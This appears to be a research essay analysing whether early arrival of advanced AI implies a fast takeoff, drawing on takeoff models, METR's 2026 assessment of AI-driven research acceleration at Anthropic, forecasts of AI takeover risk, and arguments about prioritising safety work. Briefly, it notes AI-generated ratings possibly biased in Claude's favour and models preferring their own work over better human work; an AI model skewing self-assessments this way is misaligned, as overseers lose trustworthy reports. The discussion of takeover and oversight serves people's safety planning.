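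This b also only partly indicates how long takeoff lasts. The transition from superhuman coder to superintelligence is as fast as the *AI 2027* median in 38% of all runs, but only 17% of runs have such a low b. Some runs are fast without much help from research taste because computing power keeps growing and coding keeps improving during takeoff. The comparison between 17% and 35% therefore shows how early arrival relates to one cause of fast takeoff. The link between early arrival and the actual length of takeoff could be stronger or weaker.

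The group traces part of the correlation to inputs that make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder. For instance, if ideas get harder to find only slowly, AI help with coding brings the superhuman coder sooner and AI can also improve itself faster afterward. This is a reason to expect the link in reality as well as in the model. The rest of the correlation comes from the forecasters' assumption that coding ability and research taste improve together. That assumption may well be right, since both probably depend on general reasoning, but the simulation isn't evidence for it because the forecasters built it in.

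One of the model's most influential inputs may also have obscured the link between arrival date and takeoff speed. METR pointed out that the date of an Automated Coder could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. After coding is automated, the time horizon no longer directly affects the results, so this input can spread arrival dates across two decades without making takeoff any faster when arrival is early. If researchers could estimate that input precisely, arrival date might predict takeoff speed better than the December figures suggest.

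### Time to retrain

In its second-quarter update of 2026, the AI Futures Project stopped relying on time horizon alone to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. It now also uses how much AI speeds up programmers and the revenue of the leading AI company. Another change is more relevant to takeoff. In earlier versions, the AI benefited from a better algorithm as soon as somebody found it. A company actually has to train a new model before it gets most of the benefit, so the new version explicitly simulates the leading company's training runs.

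The change makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. A month-long training run causes only a minor delay when research speed doubles every ten weeks, but it limits progress once doublings should take two weeks. The delay therefore matters most in simulation runs with a low b, which were twice as common among early arrivals. It probably narrows the difference between early and late futures for the fastest takeoffs, although the 35% figure comes from the version before the change.

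The revisions point in different directions. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, saw preliminary results from a forthcoming evaluation of AI's research taste and raised his estimate of how fast that taste improves, which makes takeoff faster. Brendan Halstead adjusted the model's output by hand in both directions. To allow for AI speeding up chip production, which the model omits, he capped the time from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability for each option. To allow for unknown delays, he gave every run a 25% chance of lasting at least six months.

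### Two models with different structures

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the world economy in which an imaginary planner divides money among chips, research, other investment and consumption. Its users choose scenarios and compare them, so it gives no counterpart to the AI Futures Project's two percentages. It does show how easily a modeller can lose the link. The user separately sets T, the effective compute needed for full automation, and Δ, the width of the FLOP gap in orders of magnitude. Automation starts at T/10^Δ and then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, C:

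share automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [log C − log(T/10^Δ)] ÷ Δ

Here f₀ is the small share automated at the start, and the logarithms are to base 10. Suppose a user expects AGI to arrive early but gradually, and so sets T to 10^31 and Δ to 8. Automation then starts at 10^23 FLOP, and a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, should already let AI do almost half of the world's work. AI can't do that much yet, so the combination is impossible, but the equation doesn't rule it out. Davidson's simulation discards such cases, whereas a *GATE* user has to check for them.

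METR built a much smaller model, with eight parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33, and sampled their values independently. Its estimates imply a wide gap between 20% and 99% automation of AI research, about 4 to 11 orders of magnitude of effective compute. But effective compute starts out growing 13-fold a year, or about 1.1 orders of magnitude, compared with the 0.4 to 0.7 that Davidson expected from human effort alone. AI's contribution then speeds up that growth, and the median run reaches 99% automation in 2032.

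Every run of METR's model starts in January 2026 with AI already able to do a quarter to a half of the work, so a run that reaches 99% sooner has had a shorter transition. If METR's guess about the starting point is right, the same is true outside the model. AI research would already have passed the 20% mark, and an early date for full automation would mean a fast takeoff. The simulations could still help to settle whether early automation of research also means fast progress from there to superintelligence. METR's model doesn't cover that period, and it is the part of the AI Futures Model with the least evidence behind it. Kokotajlo, who helped to build the AI Futures Model, trusts it less on takeoff than on arrival dates.

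### How far to trust the size of the link

Simulations are good at exposing inconsistent beliefs, such as a low training requirement combined with a very wide gap. Measuring the link is much harder, because there has been no earlier takeoff to compare with the results. METR considers even testing its own model on past data infeasible, since AI automated very little AI research before 2025. The results also depend heavily on the assumptions. When the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model, the predicted date of a superhuman coder became five years later, mostly because the group had changed how it modelled automation and only partly because of new evidence.

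The link runs in the same direction in the Full Takeoff Model, GATE and the AI Futures Model, but their results are not fully independent. All three use effective compute as the main measure of progress, and the later two are partly based on Davidson's work. The models also leave out factors that could change the size of the link.

Davidson's simulation includes AI that designs better chips, but the AI Futures Model omits the automation of both chip research and manufacturing. Because factories take time to build, this automation would do little to speed up a six-month takeoff but a great deal to speed up a six-year one. Including it would therefore shorten slow takeoffs most and make takeoff speeds after early and late arrival more similar. The omission was a main reason why Lifland, in December 2025, put the chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years at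 60% rather than the model's 43%.

Limits on very large training runs could strengthen the link between early arrival and fast takeoff. *GATE* cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), who found that moving data between chips could severely hamper training somewhere beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. If AGI needs less compute than that, companies reach it before the problem becomes serious. If it needs much more, they may hit the limit during takeoff, which would make late futures even slower. The supply of training data could have a similar effect, though none of the models treats it as a separate constraint. If good data is easy to produce, AGI would probably arrive earlier and advance faster.

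Davidson measures takeoff by what AI could readily do, which leaves out the delay between building an AI system and using it. For people trying to respond, this may be the most important omission. Suppose organisations take 18 months to adopt a new system, so the public sees the effects of the 20% mark that much later. A takeoff of 2.9 years, the median in his first run, then leaves about 17 months between those effects and full automation. A takeoff of 1.7 years, the median with the lower requirement, leaves a little over two months. The 14-month difference would determine whether a government that waits for visible economic effects has time to pass a law.

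## What measurements and forecasts of 2026 say about an early, fast transition

Slow adoption matters least inside the companies that build AI, because they can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is trained. An early, fast transition should therefore show up there first. In 2026 these companies and a few outside evaluators published measurements of how much AI already contributes to that research. Most of this evidence is about when advanced AI will arrive. There is less evidence about how fast it will advance after that, and outsiders can check less of it.

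### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The most important of these studies is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

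Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the result is right. A rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised the team.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally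 well.

The figure also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger. A company that is catching up with its rivals seems to speed up even if the frontier moves at its usual pace, so 1.4 may be a better guide to when the industry will reach a milestone.

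Revenue figures have a similar problem. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Over that time, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Growth in the total would have sped up as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if each company's growth rate had stayed the same.

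For takeoff speed, the cause of the acceleration matters more than its size. If the cause was hiring at Anthropic, AGI comes sooner but takeoff need not be faster. If the cause was AI, the next model may speed up research further. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

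### From a doubled pace to a fast takeoff

A faster pace today is compatible with very different takeoffs. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away at the old rate of progress. If research continues at twice that rate, superintelligence arrives in five years. If the rate instead keeps doubling every year, to four times and then eight times the old one, it arrives in two and a half.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers far more than twofold, because progress also depends on things other than their labour.

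The first step concerns algorithms. If better algorithms and more training compute each normally supply half the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps to its old path, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. The second step concerns experiments, which need chips as well as people. In a simple model where labour and experimental computing matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much. The same calculation gives other cases:

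| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of algorithmic progress | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |
| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times |
| 8 times | 15 times | 225 times |

Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff put their speed-up at about twelvefold on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because employees voted with emoji. But in this model, a twelvefold speed-up would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast, so the polls are at least compatible with METR's estimate.

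An earlier calculation gave a smaller figure. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, METR (2026) calculated that, if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the standard formula gives an output √8, or about 2.8, times the old one. In the table, that corresponds to an overall pace only about 1.3 times the old one. AI may have become much more useful between spring and October, or one of the two calculations may be very inaccurate.

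The table also gives a reason to doubt that takeoff will be very fast. Going from twice to four times the old pace requires more than five times as much research labour again. AI could supply that labour, since a company can run many copies of it, but the copies compete with experiments for chips. If experiments matter more than the model assumes, extra labour achieves even less. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw no clear obstacle that would stop research from speeding up further in the coming year. That finding is the assessment's most direct evidence about takeoff speed, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

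Cotra says that if acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation is superintelligence within a year. A simple model from Davidson gives about the same answer, but only if better software can keep speeding up software research without more chips. METR's measurement makes that condition more plausible but does not establish it.

### How much research AI can do

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, which may be biased in Claude's favor.

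The level is evidence about when advanced AI arrives, and its rate of increase is evidence about takeoff within AI research. If "leading" a quarter of the work is roughly what Davidson meant by readily automating 20% of tasks, that takeoff began by the summer of 2026. METR's guess of a quarter to a half in January would put the start earlier.

Estimates of how long the rest will take depend heavily on the curve fitted to the data. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of AI-led to human-led work keeps multiplying at the same rate, passes 90% in February 2027. Todd's extrapolation falls between them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Todd projects Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with the research plausibly close to fully automated by the end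 of that year. Any of these curves may bend if the remaining work is of a different kind, such as deciding which research programme to pursue.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

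The doubling since March points to early arrival, but the agents' uneven performance suggests a slower takeoff. If researchers split their time equally between those two kinds of task and had to redo whatever the agents failed at, almost half of their original work would remain. Even with instant, free agents, they would therefore finish only about twice as fast, and the serving code would take up nearly four-fifths of their remaining time. Research would speed up sharply only once agents got better at their worst tasks. Agents' success on tasks that take an afternoon is also weak evidence of how they would do on projects that last for months.

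The least impressive results came from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), in which Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded their output by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

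This is evidence for a later arrival date, because an automated researcher would have to judge results without supervision. It also weakens the inference from METR's measurement. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index, which is the same kind METR relied on, but on the real tasks Claude averaged 82% and GPT 65%. If the index can fail to show a difference that large, it could also start rising twice as fast without real research ability doing the same.

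The test gives little information about takeoff speed, because Epoch AI would need to repeat it to measure a rate of change. A pass mark can also hide progress. If a model scores just below the pass mark on many tasks, a modest improvement could lift it above the mark on most of them at about the same time.

### How forecasts moved during 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August his median was November 2027, while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland was very uncertain, giving a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after October 2070.

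The August forecast combined extrapolations of time horizon, programmers' speed-up and revenue. In a simplified version of the speed-up method, Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast as they would be without it, a gain of 1, and that this gain doubled every five months. He placed the Automated Coder at a 20-times speed-up, a gain of 19. Reaching that takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

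All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as some reason for confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for every method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, and acknowledged that they might still have leaned towards their existing views. The forecasters also compared events with their *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the AI Futures Project estimated 70 to 90%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

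METR's assessment made those forecasts outdated within three months. Lifland and colleagues used it to estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of this at less than 4%.

The group then used several methods to forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. The most informative one continues the recent improvement in AI's research taste with no further acceleration, and gives a date between July and September 2027. This is evidence only about when advanced AI arrives, since it doesn't require AI to speed up its own development any more than it already has. Extrapolating employees' reports of their own speed-ups gives mid-2028.

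Another method kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May. This method does account for further automation, but it relies on a small and unusual set of runs from a model that had just made a large error, which Lifland and colleagues could not explain. The methods also support one another less than their number suggests, because most depend on data from Anthropic.

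The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance, again assuming no deliberate slowdown, that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Its members expect a Superhuman AI Researcher only in 2027, so they must think it quite likely that getting from there to full white-collar automation would take less than a year.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate on Patel's podcast, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. If the two milestones are roughly equivalent, his forecasts imply a chance of about 10% a year until 2029 and about 3% a year from then until 2040. These probabilities fit the link between early arrival and fast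 takeoff, because much of the chance of early arrival comes from futures in which AI rapidly improves itself.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 |
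| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Toby Ord, a philosopher | Advanced AI | Median of 2038 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

These forecasters put the chance of an early-and-fast world at about 20% to somewhat over 50%. People who write detailed forecasts about AI are not a random sample of experts, and many of them read and influence each other.

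Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also told Patel in an interview that a takeover was possible within six to twelve months. A takeover requires both sufficiently powerful AI and a human failure to control it, so the arrival of powerful AI must be at least as likely as a takeover within any given period.

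Recent forecasts have erred in both directions. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps including AI that could succeed at eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August. Progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate. For 2026, according to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, but METR's estimate was higher. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI would manage 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. By early March, METR had measured about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her forecast much too conservative.

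Surveys of a wider group of experts seldom cover both when advanced AI will arrive and how fast it will then advance. AI Impacts asked about both in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The machine-learning researchers who answered gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2059. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would then become vastly better than people at every profession was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty years. The typical respondent expected neither early arrival nor fast takeoff, but we can't tell from separate medians whether the people who expected early arrival also expected fast takeoff.

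### The case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case against an early, fast transition in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting organisations to change how they work, and argue that different things limit the speed of each. Factories needed about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, organisations have good reason to adopt AI slowly.

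Read as a forecast, the essay predicts that AI's economic effects will spread over decades even if its abilities improve quickly. Much of the 2026 evidence fits this. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI found that the best models still fell short on ordinary office research. Doubling the pace of benchmark progress does not make hospitals buy software or regulators approve it any sooner.

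The forecast looks weaker inside AI companies, where few of those obstacles exist. If Anthropic's estimate is roughly right, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it in six months. Anthropic's revenue has also grown about tenfold a year for several years, though the AI Futures Project expects this to slow. That growth started from a small base, so it doesn't yet refute a prediction about decades, but a few more years at the same rate would.

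In the essay subtitled "Not all short timelines are created equal", Cotra noted that some people expect AGI soon but slow change in the physical world. Even if AI did all of battery scientists' thinking, someone would still have to run the tests and build the factories. METR's assessment is not evidence against this view, because it covers only software research at a single company.

AI has to spread before it can cause serious unemployment, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments will have many years to respond. Other serious dangers could begin inside a laboratory. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe before they use it to build its successors, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. Neither danger depends on how fast hospitals adopt AI, so a planner could expect a slow transition in the economy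 and still prepare for a fast one in AI research.

### What outsiders can see

The public has much better evidence about arrival than about takeoff. METR's estimates of how fast benchmark scores have risen are public, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks and its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Readers would need both to judge whether the acceleration will continue. According to METR, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

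Even the published figures depend on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz notes that when METR adds unreleased models, the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 to 1.9, and the data no longer fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. Someone looking only at released models could still argue for that explanation. People who watch product launches for warning signs will therefore see them late.

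A government official who read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report would probably react differently from one who read only the public version, though the two don't contradict each other. The public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, and that it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

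A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that applies if the company observes that AI has doubled the pace of progress or expects that it will. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published that judgement on November 5, sixteen weeks later. At a doubled pace, Anthropic could have made as much progress in those weeks as it previously made in more than seven months. On November 10 the company said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

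In May, an outside review by METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the claim, partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate a key field of research. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence when companies keep their strongest models to themselves, because the first such reports would have to come from inside those companies.

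Outside measurements of AI are also becoming less reliable. METR used to compare how fast programmers worked with and without AI, but in February METR (2026) reported that more and more of them were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without it. Those who remained were probably the ones AI helped least, so the results understated its effect. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task. METR's time-horizon test, meanwhile, has too few long tasks left. When Cotra reported a result of about 12 hours for one model in March, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure even as they improved.

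This leaves company leaders' own statements as one of the main public sources of warning. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that when OpenAI described in September how AI was speeding up its research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. These leaders have seen the evidence, but they also have commercial reasons to make their technology sound powerful. Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight to give their statements without seeing the same data.

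Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. If that is true, full publication would leave everyone less time to prepare. Giving a government confidential access would avoid most of that problem. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Without some such arrangement, officials might learn of a fast takeoff after much of it had passed. If AI went from automating research to outperforming every human expert in six months, another sixteen-week delay would leave them a little over two months to act.

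## Arguments for and against giving early-arrival worlds extra weight

How much effort an early-and-fast world deserves depends on its leverage as well as its probability:

priority = probability × leverage

The value of spending another hour or dollar on a scenario can be estimated by multiplying the scenario's probability by the leverage of additional work on it. Leverage falls as people add effort, so a high product is a reason to shift some work towards that scenario, but seldom a reason to put all of it there.

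The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagree about both factors. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. He defines it as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. At those odds, an hour spent preparing for arrival within five years is worth as much as an hour spent preparing for later arrival only if it would do four times as much good in the scenario it prepares for. Greenblatt, commenting on the essay, gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, so on his view early arrival needs no extra leverage to deserve half the effort. Part of the gap arises because the two forecasts use different milestones, and AI will probably automate AI research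 before it doubles the pace of all science.

Greenblatt also thinks people have more leverage if advanced AI arrives early, and that most people should focus on that case. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney (2026) lists four considerations for early dates and five for later ones. He finds the case for early dates slightly stronger and suggests planning around the date by which there is a 30% chance that advanced AI has arrived.

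### How much help others will give

Everybody who takes up AI safety in the 2030s can help if AI arrives in 2040, but only people working now can help if it arrives in 2028. Nobody knows whether making AI safe will take a hundred researcher-years or a hundred thousand. With that much uncertainty, each doubling of the total effort adds roughly the same chance of success, as Cotton-Barratt (2015) explained in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so an extra year of work helps about ten times as much in a world where the problem gets a tenth as much work.

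Fast takeoff strengthens this argument, because little new help can arrive once takeoff begins. As an invented example, suppose a thousand people work on a problem for one year before takeoff, and alarm then doubles their number every year. The problem gets 3,000 person-years of work in total if takeoff lasts one year, and 31,000 if it lasts four. On Cotton-Barratt's reasoning, a person-year of work is worth about ten times as much if takeoff lasts one year rather than four.

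That calculation counts only work done by people. During takeoff, companies could use thousands of AIs for safety research, and a few months of their work might exceed everything people had done before. Human work would then be a small share of the total even in a fast takeoff, unless people couldn't trust the AIs or companies used them for other work.

It is also unclear how neglected early arrival is today. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little about it, but he suspects that professionals who already work on AI risks have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date. He admits he can't be sure, because nobody has a full picture of the work under way. One reader disagreed about the professionals. Much of their research concerns problems other than alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend), and this reader had seen almost no reports on those other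 problems that covered how to solve them if AI came soon. Both could be right if technical researchers mostly prepare for early arrival and the rest mostly don't. Delaney suggests counting how much effort goes into preparing for each arrival date, which would help settle this.

### What planners can foresee

If advanced AI arrives in 2028, the companies, officials and methods will probably be ones that planners already know. Greenblatt thinks this makes it easier to choose useful work, and expects people to think more clearly about a near and concrete situation. Ord writes that by 2035 the United States will be in the presidential term after next, the leading AI companies may have gone bust, and export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before he wrote.

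In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) argued for waiting because of what he called "nearsightedness". People who start too soon may work on the wrong danger or the wrong solution, or do laboriously what later tools would make easy. He thought specific research done then might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. But when he wrote, surveyed experts gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The nearer the date, the less there is to gain by waiting to understand the problem better, so nearsightedness now favors direct work on early arrival.

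Planners may also have more influence over an early transition. Forethought notes that AI safety researchers have close ties to today's leading companies and would probably have less say in a government project or a Chinese one. However, the LessWrong post *Have we already lost?* (2026) judges that most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, now works at Anthropic. If another company reaches AGI first, even in 2027, the influence could be much smaller than it looks.

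A short takeoff makes it more useful to know the people in charge at the start, since they will probably still be in charge at the end. A takeoff that lasted through 2027, unlike one that lasted until 2031, would fall within a single American presidential term. But knowledge of current methods could go out of date faster. Forethought notes that today's models learn from human writing, which may make them easier to align than systems trained in other ways. If AI researchers replaced today's training methods within months, that advantage might disappear, along with much of the value of safety techniques designed for current models.

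### Where extra effort can change the outcome

Greenblatt believes that early worlds are more dangerous, and that for most kinds of work more danger means more leverage. Delaney argues that even for someone who thinks AI will probably go well, most of the remaining chance of disaster may lie in futures where it arrives unusually early. The typical disaster might then happen in a world where AI arrives by a date that the same person gave only a 20% chance of it arriving by.

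Pessimism about early-arrival worlds is a reason to give them less weight. Someone who thinks an early transition is almost certain to end in disaster may do more good by preparing for a later one, where success is possible. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games. A player who can win only by drawing one particular card should play as if that card is coming.

Both arguments can follow from one assumption, that success depends on effort along an S-shaped curve. The same extra effort changes the outcome most when the odds are close to even. In the table, an effort multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 1.5:

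| Chance of avoiding disaster without the effort | Chance with the effort | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 |
| 98% | 98.7% | 0.7 |

An optimist might put the chance of avoiding disaster at 90% if AI arrives late and 50% if it arrives early. On those estimates, the same effort achieves about three times as much in the early world. A pessimist might put the chances at 50% and 2%, in which case the effort achieves ten times as much in the late world. Fast takeoff makes disaster in an early world more likely. That can increase what effort achieves there on the optimist's estimates, but reduces it further on the pessimist's.

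Someone who sees less hope in early-arrival worlds still has to multiply leverage by probability. If early arrival has a 90% chance and late arrival 10%, planning for late arrival is only slightly better even if it offers ten times the leverage. Assuming a late date because it offers more hope ignores the probability.

The forum post *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* considers the most extreme version of the pessimist's case. It argues that if nothing people can do soon would reduce the danger, they should build up the field and do foundational research, even if they will probably die before finishing, because any chance of success is better than none. The post's author does not believe that near-term work is useless, and a reader replied that nobody could justify confidence that it is, because researchers have hardly tried. The reply is persuasive,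 but the pessimist's case only requires near-term work to be much less useful than work aimed at a later date.

Pessimism about humanity's survival can also weaken the case for reducing the danger, as Thorstad (2022) found across a range of models in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. If the risk stays high century after century, people who survive AI will probably be wiped out by something else before long. The objection matters less if most of the danger comes during takeoff and then passes, as many people who worry about early arrival expect.

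### Changing plans later

Someone who prepares for AGI in 2028 can turn to later dates if it doesn't arrive that year, but someone who has prepared for 2040 can't recover the lost time if it does. Delaney counts this as a reason to start with early arrival, though he makes an exception for work that nobody can rush at the end, such as building a community.

That exception could weaken much of the argument. A person who always expects AI within two years will never begin a project that takes five. After publishing *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, Ord thought there was no time to write another. He now thinks he overestimated the strength of that reason. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI only a 20% chance of arriving before then, so the project keeps about 80% of its expected value.

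Some plans for early arrival are also hard to reverse. People who speak as though AI will arrive by a certain year may lose credibility if it doesn't, and Ord expects this to happen to some of them in 2027. A foundation that spends its endowment on an emergency can't get the money back.

If takeoff is slow, people who planned for advanced AI to arrive late can correct part of their mistake by hiring, passing laws and redirecting research once AI begins to take over work. A fast takeoff leaves little time for this, so starting late becomes a more serious mistake.

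### Whether the work carries over

Greenblatt's other main argument is that work aimed at early arrival stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early. For example, a method for monitoring today's AI agents can improve along with the agents, but outreach to schoolchildren won't help in a crisis in 2028. He adds that people who focus on early arrival should still check that they wouldn't do harm if AI comes later. Forethought accepts part of Greenblatt's argument, since researchers who work together on urgent problems also form a community that can go on to other problems, but it argues that putting off all long-term work has drawbacks.

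Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that long-term research is more useful in early-arrival worlds than it seems. His example is the theory of how ideal agents reason and make decisions, which people alone might need decades to make practical. If AIs that can do research arrive first, they could start from a half-developed theory and finish it. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study.

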